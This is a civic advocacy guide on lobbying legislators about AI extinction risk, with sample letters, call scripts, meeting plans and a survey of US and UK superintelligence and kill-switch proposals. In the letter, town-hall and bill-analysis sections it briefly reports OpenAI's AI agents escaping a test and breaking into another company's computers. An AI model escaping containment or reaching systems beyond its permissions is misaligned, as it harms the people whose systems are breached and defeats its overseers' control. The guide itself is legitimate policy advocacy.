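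Non-experts who write "I am worried" instead of making a prediction are describing their own concern, on which they are the best authority. Some readers may find this weaker, but a staffer can accurately record it as a constituent's concern, while a prediction of doom invites argument over whether it is true.

"Will" becomes "could", because even the most worried survey respondents and signatories describe a risk, not a certainty. "AI" becomes "AI systems that people cannot control", so the legislator does not think the writer is afraid of everyday chatbots. The phrase also identifies what has to go wrong first, and therefore what a law might prevent. "Kill us all" becomes "human extinction", which means the same thing but sounds less sensational. Softening it to "serious harm" would hide what the writer is worried about.

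The second sentence supplies the authority that the writer lacks. It names two scientists and leaves out the company leaders who also signed, so a skeptical reader has less reason to suspect a financial motive. It also gives the year, because a signature from 2023 does not show what the signer thinks now. The opening words about other experts weaken the claim slightly, but they show a staffer who already knows about the disagreement that the writer is not hiding it.

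The third sentence describes an event that has already happened. It names OpenAI and the month so that a staffer can find the story quickly, and it states that the incident was not a catastrophe. The conclusion is deliberately narrow because one break-in during a test shows that containment can fail, but not that a more capable system would escape permanently or harm anyone if it did. If the writer has space for a fourth sentence about the evidence, the most useful fact to add is that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test.

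## Choosing a request a legislator can act on

A legislator who believes a warning about AI still needs something to do about it. The parliamentarian who asked García Martínez what they could do had good reason to ask, because superintelligence is unlike the problems MPs usually handle. An MP knows whom to write to if the buses are too infrequent for people to get to work, but no single lawmaker can change the course of AI development, so even a worried one may do nothing.

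A request, which advocates call "the ask", is the specific action a citizen wants the legislator to take. If a letter doesn't contain one, a busy staffer would have to think of one, and will probably just send a sympathetic reply instead.

ControlAI first asked parliamentarians to sign its statement, and discussed a ban on superintelligence with them later. In December 2025, according to García Martínez, MPs called for a ban in debates and newspaper articles, and asked about extinction risk in committee. In January, members of the Lords repeatedly asked ministers whether the government would consider a ban. None of these actions required a majority. García Martínez is describing her own campaign's success, but Parliament publishes its debates, so anyone can check what was said.

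### Four tests for a request

A good request is within the legislator's own powers. No legislator can carry out "Stop companies from building superintelligence" alone. A member of the House of Representatives can act on "Co-sponsor the Kill Switch Act," but a senator can't, because senators can only co-sponsor Senate bills.

The request should also suit the legislator's committee and level of government. AI bills go to many committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft in June 2026, then split it into separate bills because it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. A member of the committee that holds a bill can press for a hearing and propose changes. Other members can co-sponsor the bill or write to the chair.

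A constituent should request something specific enough to check later whether the legislator did it. Co-sponsorships and written parliamentary questions are public, but nobody can check whether a member has "taken AI seriously". Combining several requests makes checking harder. After the November 2026 elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development, federal regulation and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that these are three separate policies. An office that receives all three in one letter can reply that the member "supports sensible regulation" without addressing the pause or the ban.

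Finally, the request has to suit the moment. In December 2026, this test rules out many requests that would have been reasonable in September.

### Why bill numbers expire in January 2027

Each US Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not become law by its end lapses. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A sponsor who wants to continue must reintroduce the bill, which then gets a new number, perhaps different wording, and an empty list of co-sponsors. A constituent who asks for support for "H.R. 9917" in February 2027 will be citing a lapsed bill, or an unrelated one that now has the same number. It is safer to give the bill's title and sponsor, and to look up the current number on Congress's website on the day of writing.

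Ted Lieu wanted a vote on the Kill Switch Act by the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress, but the bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Bernie Sanders has said he will revive his superintelligence bill in January, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports. A constituent who writes in December can therefore ask a member to become an original co-sponsor, one whose name is on the bill when it is introduced.

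Republican legislators are worth writing to even though their party will be in the minority in both chambers. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But President Trump can veto their bills, and he has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even if everyone voted and every Democrat supported the bill, it would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

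Congress could get around a veto by putting AI rules into one of the routine bills it has to pass every year, the policy analyst Ed Mills told Reuters (*Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress*, Claims Journal, 2026). Mills also thinks a crisis could create enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. Sanders believes Trump might be persuaded because "he changes his mind every day" (McQue, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, 2026).

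In early 2027, a request for a hearing probably has a better chance than a request for a new law, because a hearing doesn't need the president's signature. In October, senior Democrats on several House committees asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report any cases of AI acting in ways its designers didn't intend. Democrats will chair those committees from January and can compel executives to testify, so a citizen could ask them to question the companies about their answers.

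Constituents should also check who sits on which committee. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, has not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming chairs are lobbying against it to protect their powers.

Timing matters in Britain too. Parliament can amend a bill only while considering it, and most unfinished bills lapse at the end of a session unless MPs agree to carry them over.

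### The main proposals in December 2026

| Proposal | What it would do | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) | Ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has set rules | In committee in both chambers; Sanders plans to revive it |
| Greg Casar's narrower bill | Ban AI that repeatedly designs better AI, until people have more control over the process | An idea for the next Congress |
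| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Make developers keep the ability to shut down powerful systems, and let the government order them to do so | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Require safety plans, incident reports and independent audits | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee |
| Dario Amodei's November outline | Require risk assessments, audits and a delay before a new model helps build the next | A company leader's proposal, not a bill |
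| New Clause 12 (UK) | Let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency | Proposed in March; the Commons had not considered it by early May |
| Oregon's purchasing order | Develop safeguards for the AI that the state buys | The governor issued it on 23 September |

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September, goes furthest and provides for prison sentences of up to 20 years. The pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, according to Landes. AP's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

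The main objection to the bill is that it would ban much more than superintelligence. It would outlaw any system with one of six "precursor" traits, the first being the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors say in their press release that today's models already automate such research. If they do, the permanent ban would apply to AI that companies already use. Supporters may welcome that, but a constituent who tells a legislator that the bill only concerns future machines would be misdescribing it.

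It's also easy to quote the wrong definition. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar released before introducing the bill, describes it as covering systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. AP describes the introduced version as covering systems that exceed them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's overview, presents some of the precursor traits as the definition of superintelligence. Anyone who asks a legislator to support the bill should read its definitions section first.

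Casar's narrower idea is a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thinks some Republicans might support it. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a similar ban that would last until federal safeguards exist. It is hard to define what such a ban should cover, because AI already helps with AI research. The non-profit evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was being used in research and development. When an interviewer asked Casar how a ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it, according to Reason.

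The Kill Switch Act has a Republican co-author, Nathaniel Moran, and a sponsor who joins the House Democratic leadership in January. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million the year before. Companies would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and could be fined $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

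But the Kill Switch Act might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which happened just before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill applies to systems a company offers to others, and to incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, and one of the models involved was unreleased. A constituent could ask a member of Congress to close this gap, which would take an amendment of a few lines.

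Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House audit bill, in July. The Commerce Department would license the independent auditors. According to Crowell & Moring, the department could also suspend a company's development or internal use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", so the bill seems to cover unreleased systems that the Kill Switch Act would miss.

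Critics of the FRONTIER Act object most to its effect on state laws. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. One set of rules would be simpler for companies, but if the federal rules were weak, states could not go further. On 19 November, Trahan described a revised version that would let states keep stronger protections, but a week later she had not published the text. A constituent can support the audits and ask for that change in the same request.

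Amodei's outline isn't a bill, so a member of Congress cannot co-sponsor it, but they can say publicly whether they support one part of it, such as outside evaluators inside AI companies. David Sacks's objection about costs also applies to the FRONTIER Act's audits. A constituent who wants such a measure does not need to mention Amodei.

New Clause 12, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted with ControlAI's input, would amend Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to lgonza, it covers emergencies likely to cause large-scale disruption to infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life, and would require ministers to report on possible causes, including superintelligence. Its obvious weakness is that it would not let a British minister switch off a data centre in Texas. It would also take effect only once an emergency had begun or was likely,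 when shutting the system down might no longer be enough.

States can act without waiting for Congress. Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, ordered officials to develop purchasing safeguards that include independent safety reviews and to consider a kill switch for some systems, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. These measures would affect only AI that the state buys, and a company could sell elsewhere. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced a broader framework covering advanced AI, workers and children.

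Federal opposition is a risk for both states. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) explains that in December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to challenge state laws that impede American leadership in AI, and threatened to withhold infrastructure funds from states that kept them. Many Republicans, however, had earlier joined the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation.

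### Whether to ask for a ban or for safety standards

Legislators who fear extinction may not support a ban. Lieu signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but in October 2026 he agreed with the Republican Brett Guthrie that slowing AI development was not an option. Guthrie's main reason was that he expects China to continue developing AI whatever the United States does. Both legislators supported a kill switch.

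The best argument for a ban is that safety standards only work if someone can test for safety. There is no accepted safety test for a superintelligence, and testing may be getting harder. Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for compulsory audits, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee. If auditors can't detect the danger, an audit law could give official approval to a system that nobody should have built.

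Standards can apply to today's systems without a legal definition of superintelligence, which would be hard to write and harder to enforce. They also have more support in both parties than a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but preferred "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Audits and incident reports would also produce evidence that could later strengthen or weaken the case for a ban.

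The two approaches overlap. The Sanders-Casar bill would set up rules and approvals for advanced AI below superintelligence, and the FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a company's work in an emergency. The bills differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could continue unless the government found an imminent danger. The Sanders-Casar bill would require companies to stop until the government had written rules, and then to get its approval before deploying an advanced system.

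Polls do not settle which request to make. In the Quinnipiac and CBS News polls, most Americans wanted independent safety standards and very few wanted to stop AI completely. But a ban on superintelligence would still allow most uses of AI, so opposition to stopping all AI is weak evidence of how people would view that ban.

A constituent should decide which parts of a request matter most before the meeting. García Martínez compares this to construction, where losing a building permit by insisting on a particular windowsill makes no sense. Someone who thinks nobody can build superintelligence safely should say so, but can still ask a legislator who won't go further to support audits as a first step. They should add that audits would not be enough, or the office may record that the constituent is satisfied. A constituent who only wants independent testing should not ask for a ban just because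 a campaign's template does.

### Matching the request to the legislator

A committee member can question witnesses and influence a bill while it is still easy to change. A constituent should find out what the committee is about to do and suggest one question or one change to the bill. "Ask OpenAI how quickly it would now notice an escaped agent" is better than a request for a hearing on AI safety in general, because a staffer can copy the question into the member's briefing notes.

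Backbenchers, and members of Congress who don't sit on a relevant committee, can still put pressure on those who control the agenda. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties urged House leaders in September 2026 to speed up pending AI bills. A constituent could ask a member to join a similar letter in January. A British backbencher can send a minister a written question, which takes little time and doesn't require voting against the party.

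The right request to make of a state legislator depends on the state. Denford and colleagues studied 385 AI-related state bills and found that wealthier, younger and Democratic-leaning states tended to introduce more of them. They say some states are held back by a lack of money and staff, and others by political opposition to regulation. A legislator in a poorer state might reasonably refuse to create a new AI agency but agree to a rule for state purchases. Where opposition is political, a Republican sponsor and a narrow bill may help more than extra funding. The study's data end in October 2025. The 2026 elections gave Democrats full control of six more states, so some legislators now have options they lacked a year ago.

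Newly elected members have no voting record in Congress and may not know their committees yet, but many have recently made promises. Abdul El-Sayed, the incoming Democratic senator from Michigan, has proposed banning superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, and creating an independent safety agency. Scott Wiener, who wrote several AI laws in California and is about to enter the House, wants independently verified safety standards. Constituents can ask these members which bill will contain the promise and when the member will introduce it. If a new member has said nothing about AI, constituents would do better to ask for a meeting with the staffer who will handle the subject.

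Suppose three constituents in early 2027 worry that a company could lose control of an AI system while still testing it, as OpenAI did. Their concern could become three requests.

The first lives in the district of a member of the House Homeland Security Committee:

> When the AI Kill Switch Act is introduced again, will you propose or support an amendment to cover unreleased models and incidents that begin during testing?

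The member can propose this in committee if the new bill also goes there and still has the gap. The constituent can check by comparing the old and new texts and reading the committee's record of amendments. A House member on another committee could co-sponsor the bill and ask Lieu to make the change.

The second constituent writes to an Oregon state representative:

> Will you sponsor a bill to require independent safety reviews of the AI our state buys, so that a future governor can't simply withdraw the requirement?

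This is within a state legislator's powers and builds on something the governor has already started. It could give companies that want Oregon's business a reason to let outsiders examine their systems, though it would not stop an accident inside OpenAI. The constituent can see whether the representative files a bill.

The third has a Labour MP who sits on no relevant committee and has never spoken about AI:

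> Will you ask the technology secretary in writing whether ministers can order a British data centre to shut down an AI system that its developer can't control?

The MP can do this without supporting New Clause 12 or accepting that extinction is likely, and Parliament will publish the answer. If the minister replies that no such power exists, the constituent can write again and ask the MP to support giving ministers one, through New Clause 12 or, if that is no longer available, an amendment to a later bill.

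## Writing, calling and meeting

Suppose the third constituent is Dawn Hargreaves, a gas engineer in the invented town of Marlbury. She still has to get her question for the technology secretary to her MP. The easiest way to begin is with a letter or email, which she can refer to if she later phones or asks for a meeting.

### A letter or email

Hargreaves could write to the technology secretary herself, but WriteToThem's *Questions and answers* suggests that people contact ministers through their own MP. An MP will pass on a constituent's concern even if they disagree with it, send back the minister's response, and chase the minister if none comes. WriteToThem is a free website that finds a person's representatives from their postcode and delivers the message. Her letter could read:

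> Subject: Can ministers order an AI system to shut down?
>
> Dear Ms Holt,
>
> I live in Marlbury, where I service gas boilers. Will you ask the technology secretary in writing whether ministers can order a British data centre to shut down an AI system that its developer can't control?
>
> When I go into a house, the first thing I find is the valve that turns off the gas. I'm worried that companies will build AI that nobody can turn off, and that this could lead to human extinction. I'm not an AI expert, but Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, has warned about that risk, though other scientists think it is very unlikely. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test and broke into another company's computers. It wasn't a catastrophe, but OpenAI took about a week to notice.
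>
> You asked ministers about the cyberattack on our hospital last spring, so I hope you'll want to know the answer too.
>
> I belong to a local PauseAI group, but I wrote this myself and nobody pays me.
>
> Please send me the minister's reply when it comes.
>
> Yours sincerely,
> Dawn Hargreaves
> 8 Tanner's Row, Marlbury (postcode and phone number)

The subject line summarizes the request, so a staffer can file the email correctly before opening it. "Concerns about AI" would be too vague for that. Her first sentence shows that she is a constituent, which staff check first, and gives her job because she mentions the gas valve later. The request comes immediately after, so a staffer who reads no further knows what she wants. The MP can submit her question almost word for word.

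The sentence about the valve is the only one unique to the writer. It explains why a gas engineer cares whether an off switch exists, though it proves nothing about AI. She then states her main worry in her own name, including the word "extinction", and describes loss of control as "AI that nobody can turn off" so that the MP doesn't need a definition. The sentences about Hinton and OpenAI add an expert's warning and a recent event, both of which the MP can look up.

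Her reference to the hospital shows that she has looked up the MP's record, which she can do on TheyWorkForYou, WriteToThem's sister site. If the MP has never said anything relevant, she should leave the sentence out. She volunteers that she belongs to PauseAI, a network of groups that want a worldwide pause in the development of the most powerful AI. Her last sentence makes it harder for the office to close the matter with a standard reply, and gives her a reason to write again if she hears nothing. She includes a phone number because some representatives prefer to call.

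An American could use the same structure, with a ZIP code and, if the request concerns a bill, its title and sponsor.

The template in ControlAI's *Write to your representative* is polite and takes very little time to send, but it doesn't ask the official to call for new laws and help form a coalition to ban superintelligence until the sixth paragraph. It includes nothing about the sender except blanks for a name and constituency. A sender could move the request to the top and replace the first two paragraphs with who they are and why they care. WriteToThem blocks identical messages, so an unedited copy might not get through there.

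The Center for AI Safety's *Reach Your Officials About AI* offers to draft and send a "personalized" message based on the topics a visitor selects. An office learns very little about a person from a list of selected topics. But visitors can edit the draft before it is sent, and adding one sentence like the one about the gas valve would improve it a lot.

### A phone call

In an American district office, the person who answers the phone is typically a staff assistant, according to ANCOR's *Contacting Members of Congress*, a guide for people who work in disability services. The assistant needs to know who is calling and what they want. This script takes about 40 seconds:

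> Hello, my name is Ray Delgado. I'm a constituent, and I live at 20 Cedar Road in Millbrook. I'd like Representative Dale to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act when it comes back in the new Congress. The bill would make companies keep the ability to shut down their most powerful AI systems. I'm worried that people could lose control of AI for good, and that this could end in human extinction. Has the representative taken a position on the bill? Please record that I support it. Thank you for your help.

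Delgado should stop after his question and let the assistant answer. The assistant will most likely say "I don't know", but if he or she gives a clear position, Delgado will know what to write next. He asks the assistant to record him as in favour because many offices log only the subject of a message, not the person's position.

A real script about AI, in 5 Calls' *Protect State-Level AI Regulation*, is even shorter. The caller gives their name, city and ZIP code, demands that the legislator oppose any attempt to block state AI laws, and gives one reason. The reason includes a complaint about "billionaire CEOs", which is safe to keep when calling a sympathetic office but gains nothing with an undecided one, and "I'd like" works as well as "demand".

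Some people find voicemail less frightening. At PauseAI Phoenix's *Grassroots action workshop* in Arizona, volunteers used an online tool that connects a caller to their representative and both senators in turn. The organisers pointed out that anyone who calls Washington in the evening will reach a machine and can re-record a bad attempt. A voicemail can still count, and 5 Calls tells callers to leave their full street address to make sure that it does. But a caller who leaves a voicemail can't learn the legislator's position or show, by answering a question, that they understand the bill. A daytime call is therefore better for anyone who can manage one, and a voicemail followed by an email is the best alternative.

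### A question in public

Town halls are often small. In Roll Call's *How Citizens Can Influence Congress at Town Hall Meetings* (2015), a former congressional press secretary who attended about 100 of them wrote that most drew around two dozen people. That figure is more than a decade old, and a meeting about a controversial subject can be far bigger. The article advises people to arrive early and talk to the senior district staffer, who attends every town hall. Constituents can give that staffer a written copy of their question with a phone number, which is useful even if the chair never calls on them.

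"What are you going to do about AI?" lets a legislator talk about jobs, innovation and China for three minutes. "Do you believe AI could kill us all?" is easy to avoid too, because the legislator can say that experts disagree. A better question asks for a decision:

> I'm worried that people could permanently lose control of AI. In July, OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test and broke into another company, and OpenAI took about a week to notice. Will you vote for a law that makes AI companies report incidents like that to the government?

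The legislator can answer yes or no, and everyone in the room can tell if they avoid the question. The request is also modest enough that a refusal needs an explanation. An experienced politician will probably say they would have to see the bill. The constituent can then ask, "What would it have to say for you to support it?", and write down the answer.

*Make your voice heard on AI Safety* directs Germans to Abgeordnetenwatch, a website where anyone can put a question to a member of the Bundestag or the European Parliament, and both the question and the reply are public.

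British MPs hold surgeries, where constituents can speak to them privately for 10 to 15 minutes, according to *AI safety we are not getting through*, a forum post by someone who had discussed superintelligence with a shadow minister. People usually bring personal problems, but they can also raise policy. Hargreaves would have time for her request, the gas valve, one piece of evidence and the MP's questions. WriteToThem recommends surgeries to people whose letters have gone unanswered.

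### Getting a meeting and preparing for it

Constituents have an advantage in getting appointments. One House scheduler told the Congressional Management Foundation that nothing mattered more than having a constituent among the visitors, according to Roll Call's *Report Outlines Constituent Meeting Do's and Don'ts* (2014). Legislators rarely offer a meeting before a constituent asks for one, but a campaigner commenting on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* mentions a volunteer in Tasmania whose single letter to an MP brought such an offer.

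In Washington, the visitor will almost certainly meet a staffer. Thorn Run Partners' *Congressional Meetings 101* (2025), a primer from a lobbying firm, says the right person is the legislative assistant or legislative director who handles the issue. The surest way to find that person is to phone and ask, "Who covers artificial intelligence?" AGU's *Meet with Lawmakers Toolkit*, which a scientific society wrote for its members, recommends then sending that person a short email with the visitor's home town, work, subject and preferred time.

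PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide* tells people to expect a four-to-six-week wait and to phone if they hear nothing for two weeks. AGU suggests following up after a few days. A short call after a week is unlikely to annoy anyone, and it may show that the request went to the wrong person.

The guides also disagree about where to meet. PauseAI ranks the Washington office first, even for a video call, because staff there work on policy while district staff mostly help people with federal agencies. The former press secretary in Roll Call thinks people underrate district staff. The Congressional Management Foundation, in advice carried by the trade publication CSP Daily News, says meetings away from Capitol Hill tend to be better because there are fewer interruptions. The best choice depends on who will attend. For a request to amend a bill, a video call with the legislative assistant in Washington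 is free and reaches the person who would draft the amendment. If the member is home during a recess and willing to meet, that meeting is worth more than one with staff in either office.

Most visitors apparently arrive underprepared. Nearly nine out of ten senior staffers said the typical constituent could be better prepared, according to a 2014 Foundation survey cited by CSP Daily News. The Foundation trains advocacy groups, so it benefits from this finding. Preparing takes only about an hour. PauseAI suggests finding out what the legislator has said about AI, which committees they sit on, which AI bills they have co-sponsored, and the priorities listed on their website. In Britain, leticiagarcia searches Hansard, the official record of debates. AGU adds that visitors should find something recent to thank the legislator for, even if they disagree with most of what the legislator does.

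### Thirty minutes, minute by minute

Two sample agendas divide a half-hour meeting differently. PauseAI's allots five minutes to introductions, ten to the problem, five to the request and ten to questions to the staffer. Torres's *Congressional Briefing Printouts* includes a *Meeting Cheat Sheet* for meetings in Washington in April 2026. The sheet leaves the request and all discussion until minute 22, although it also tells visitors not to dominate the conversation.

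AGU puts the request before the reasons for it, which is safer because congressional meetings often get cut short. In *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a volunteer describes going to see Representative Veronica Escobar of Texas, who was delayed by a vote and could only drop in to say hello. The timetable below follows AGU's order and repeats the request near the end.

| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
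| 0–4 | The visitors give their names, towns and jobs, thank the office for something specific, and mention any group that helped them |
| 4–5 | The main speaker makes the request in one sentence |
| 5–12 | The same person makes the case |
| 12–20 | The staffer asks questions, and the visitors ask what the legislator thinks |
| 20–25 | The main speaker repeats the request and asks when to expect an answer |
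| 25–30 | The visitors hand over one page, ask whom else they should talk to, and thank the staffer |

Visitors should arrive 15 minutes early with photo identification. Thorn Run Partners warns that the meeting may take place in a busy reception area or a corridor, so visitors should not rely on slides. García Martínez recommends wearing a suit and checking one's bag carefully, having once seen security guards in Parliament delay a visitor for carrying a can of chickpeas.

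Four minutes is enough for introductions if there are no more than four visitors. The staffer should also introduce themselves, because someone who studied computer science needs a different explanation from someone who covers AI along with farming and transport. García Martínez now accepts if the staffer offers coffee. She once declined because the queue was long and time was short, but a colleague accepted and later told her that visitors who rush through their points seem to want something and then leave.

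Delgado might say, "We'd like Representative Dale to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, and I'll explain why." His case needs only three parts of about two minutes each: why he personally cares, what Hinton and other scientists have warned about, and what happened at Hugging Face. That leaves a minute to say what the bill would and wouldn't do. leticiagarcia advises speaking slowly, which also helps a nervous person.

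Two people can divide the case between them. The volunteer in *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* did this in several meetings. In one, the volunteer explained the technology and a colleague handled policy. In another, an engineer explained AI and the volunteer covered policy. The volunteer had worked on a book about superintelligence and so had more background than most citizens, but two amateurs can also share the work, with the constituent speaking first. In a New Jersey congressman's office, the volunteer was not a constituent, and a companion who was did most of the talking.

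The visitors should stop presenting by minute 12, even if they have more to say. PauseAI suggests asking about the legislator's position on technology, their priorities for the session, and any movement the staffer has seen on the issue in Congress. The answers may change the request. If the staffer says that Representative Dale never co-sponsors a bill before a committee hearing, Delgado can ask for a letter requesting a hearing. leticiagarcia likes talking to staffers because they ask more questions than politicians do and say openly what they haven't understood.

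When Delgado repeats the request, the staffer will probably say that they can't speak for the representative but will get back to him. PauseAI tells volunteers to expect this. Delgado can set a date for the follow-up by asking, "Could I call you on the 20th?"

The handout should fit on one page because the staffer may have to summarise it for the legislator in a minute, though PauseAI suggests two pages and Torres offers four. AGU's test is whether someone unfamiliar with the subject can understand the main points. Delgado's page could start with his request and the bill's title and sponsor, followed by three sentences of explanation, where to find OpenAI's report, and his name, address and phone number. If a campaign wrote any of it, he should disclose that on the page.

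Visitors should check every figure in a campaign's material before repeating it. The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, but *Meeting Cheat Sheet* wrongly suggests replying to "Experts disagree" by saying that they disagree about whether the risk is 10% or 50%, and that "Even the floor is 10%." The cheat sheet also describes García Martínez's 140 briefings as congressional, when they were with British politicians.

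The plan should also work in five minutes, in case a vote or a late start shortens the meeting. Delgado would then give his name and town, make the request, explain why he cares and hand over the page.

### Whether to sound the alarm or build rapport

*Tips for effective lobbying*, on PauseAI's international website, advises people to be blunt with politicians, warning that "we cannot afford to mince words and tone everything down". It tells them to say "This is an emergency" and "This is an existential risk", and to ask for a pause in training AI and a global treaty. leticiagarcia, by contrast, recommends smiling, remembering names, asking politicians about their own concerns and listening to the answers. *Meeting Cheat Sheet* tells visitors not to "lead with doom" or be alarmist.

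They agree on more than this suggests. leticiagarcia thinks that when people believe humanity could go extinct, hiding it helps no one. PauseAI's American guide sets aside a third of the meeting for questions to the staffer and tells visitors to express gratitude. *One year of PauseAI UK*, by the person who runs the British group, describes the group's tone as more measured than a typical advocacy group's. At PauseAI US's conference in Washington, one talk praised "moralizing, confrontational advocacy", but the volunteer who reported this found that the lobbying workshop taught polite, professional conversation. Much of the difference comes from these groups talking differently at a protest than in an office.

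The remaining disagreement is about how much urgency to express, and nobody has tested this on legislators. The argument for saying "emergency" is that the office may otherwise treat a calm visitor's concern as an ordinary complaint. But a visitor who uses the word tells the staffer how to feel before giving a reason, and the word fits badly with a request for a written question or a co-sponsorship. A constituent can say once, plainly, "I think this could kill everyone, and I don't think we have long to prevent it," and spend the rest of the time on evidence and the request. This is honest about the urgency and leaves the staffer room to disagree.

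Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner who spoke at the Washington conference, gave an example of how staying calm can help. A famously rude staffer once asked him whether he was one of "the idiots who want China to win". Leahy replied that of course a pause by one country would be dumb, and that rivals in an arms race should negotiate, as they did in the Cold War. The staffer reportedly said "huh". Leahy also advised volunteers to say "multilateral agreement" rather than "treaty", because the Senate has to ratify a treaty. One volunteer who heard him thought this mattered more for think tank experts than for constituents, and "treaty" is easier to understand.

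PauseAI's advice to press several points at once is harder to defend. Its international tips cover urgency, existential risk, a pause, coalitions with other countries and a treaty. At the Washington conference, volunteers led with two requests, a treaty and a public statement on extinction risk, and kept the AI Risk Evaluation Act in reserve as a compromise. *Meeting Cheat Sheet* lists three requests, a briefing, a ban through national security agencies, and an international treaty. An organisation that visits 60 offices may want to see which idea gets a response, but a constituent with one meeting does better keeping to one or two points, as civil servants recommend, because a staffer with three requests to report can choose the easiest.

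### Following up

Under the timetable in PauseAI's American guide, visitors email the same day to thank the staffer and repeat the request, write again after two weeks with any extra information, and ask for another meeting after four weeks or more if there is something to discuss. Delgado's first email could be two sentences, plus the answer to any question he couldn't answer at the meeting.

When an office doesn't reply, it usually means very little. leticiagarcia "relentlessly" followed up with politicians who hadn't replied, and none of them got angry. Some even thanked her. She thinks success often depends on being at the top of the inbox at the right moment, and she never scolds anyone for being slow. One local organiser at the Washington conference described contacting his representative's office for weeks until it agreed. Both were asking for an answer they hadn't had, which is more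 reasonable than repeating a request the office has already refused.

Advice varies on how often to write to legislators about policy in general. PauseAI Phoenix calls lobbying "a numbers game" and suggests contact once a month or once a week. Dissent Games' *Writing to your elected representative* (2020), a personal blog, recommends one letter every three or four weeks at most, to avoid annoying the MP's researcher. Staff tend to learn to skip weekly letters that repeat the last one, so monthly is a sensible limit, and each letter should contain something new, such as a minister's answer, a committee date or a recent incident.

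In its international tips, PauseAI also encourages people to send a politician regular updates on AI and become their adviser, since these volunteers probably know more about AI than most people. A constituent can usefully send an article, but one who starts advising an MP after six months of reading about AI is claiming expertise, and a single technical question could show that they lack it.

Staffers are hard to read because they are supposed to make visitors feel heard, as the volunteer in Washington noticed, so their politeness is not a sign of interest. leticiagarcia looks for actions that take effort or put a politician's reputation at risk, such as backing the campaign in public, introducing a colleague, or offering to sponsor an event in Parliament. She also notices when a politician writes something down, though a note may only mean that the point was new. A constituent could also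 look for smaller signs, such as a staffer asking for the text of the bill, calling back on the agreed date, or explaining what is stopping the legislator from agreeing.

These signs can appear only after the meeting, as one first-time visitor found. In *Possible mistake EAs are making*, a constituent in Oxford describes writing to an MP in 2026 with the help of PauseAI UK, which was campaigning to make AI companies liable for damage that their models cause. Three constituents met the MP together, expecting ten minutes and getting 45. The MP was sympathetic but had somewhat different worries, hadn't yet read the open letter they had brought, and promised only to follow up, but later signed the letter. This is a single account by someone pleased with the result, and people whose MPs never replied are less likely to write about it.

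Legislators can legitimately refuse a request. UK Parliament's *Contact your MP* explains that an MP may decline to support something that conflicts with party policy, and the House of Commons Library's *A guide to casework* says that MPs can't support every cause. After a clear no, the constituent should thank the office, ask what would change the legislator's mind, and drop that request until circumstances change, for example through a new bill, a serious incident or a new committee seat. If a letter, a reminder and a phone call over two months all go unanswered, attending a surgery or town hall is a better use of time than sending a fourth message. Constituents should stop contacting the office if it asks them to.

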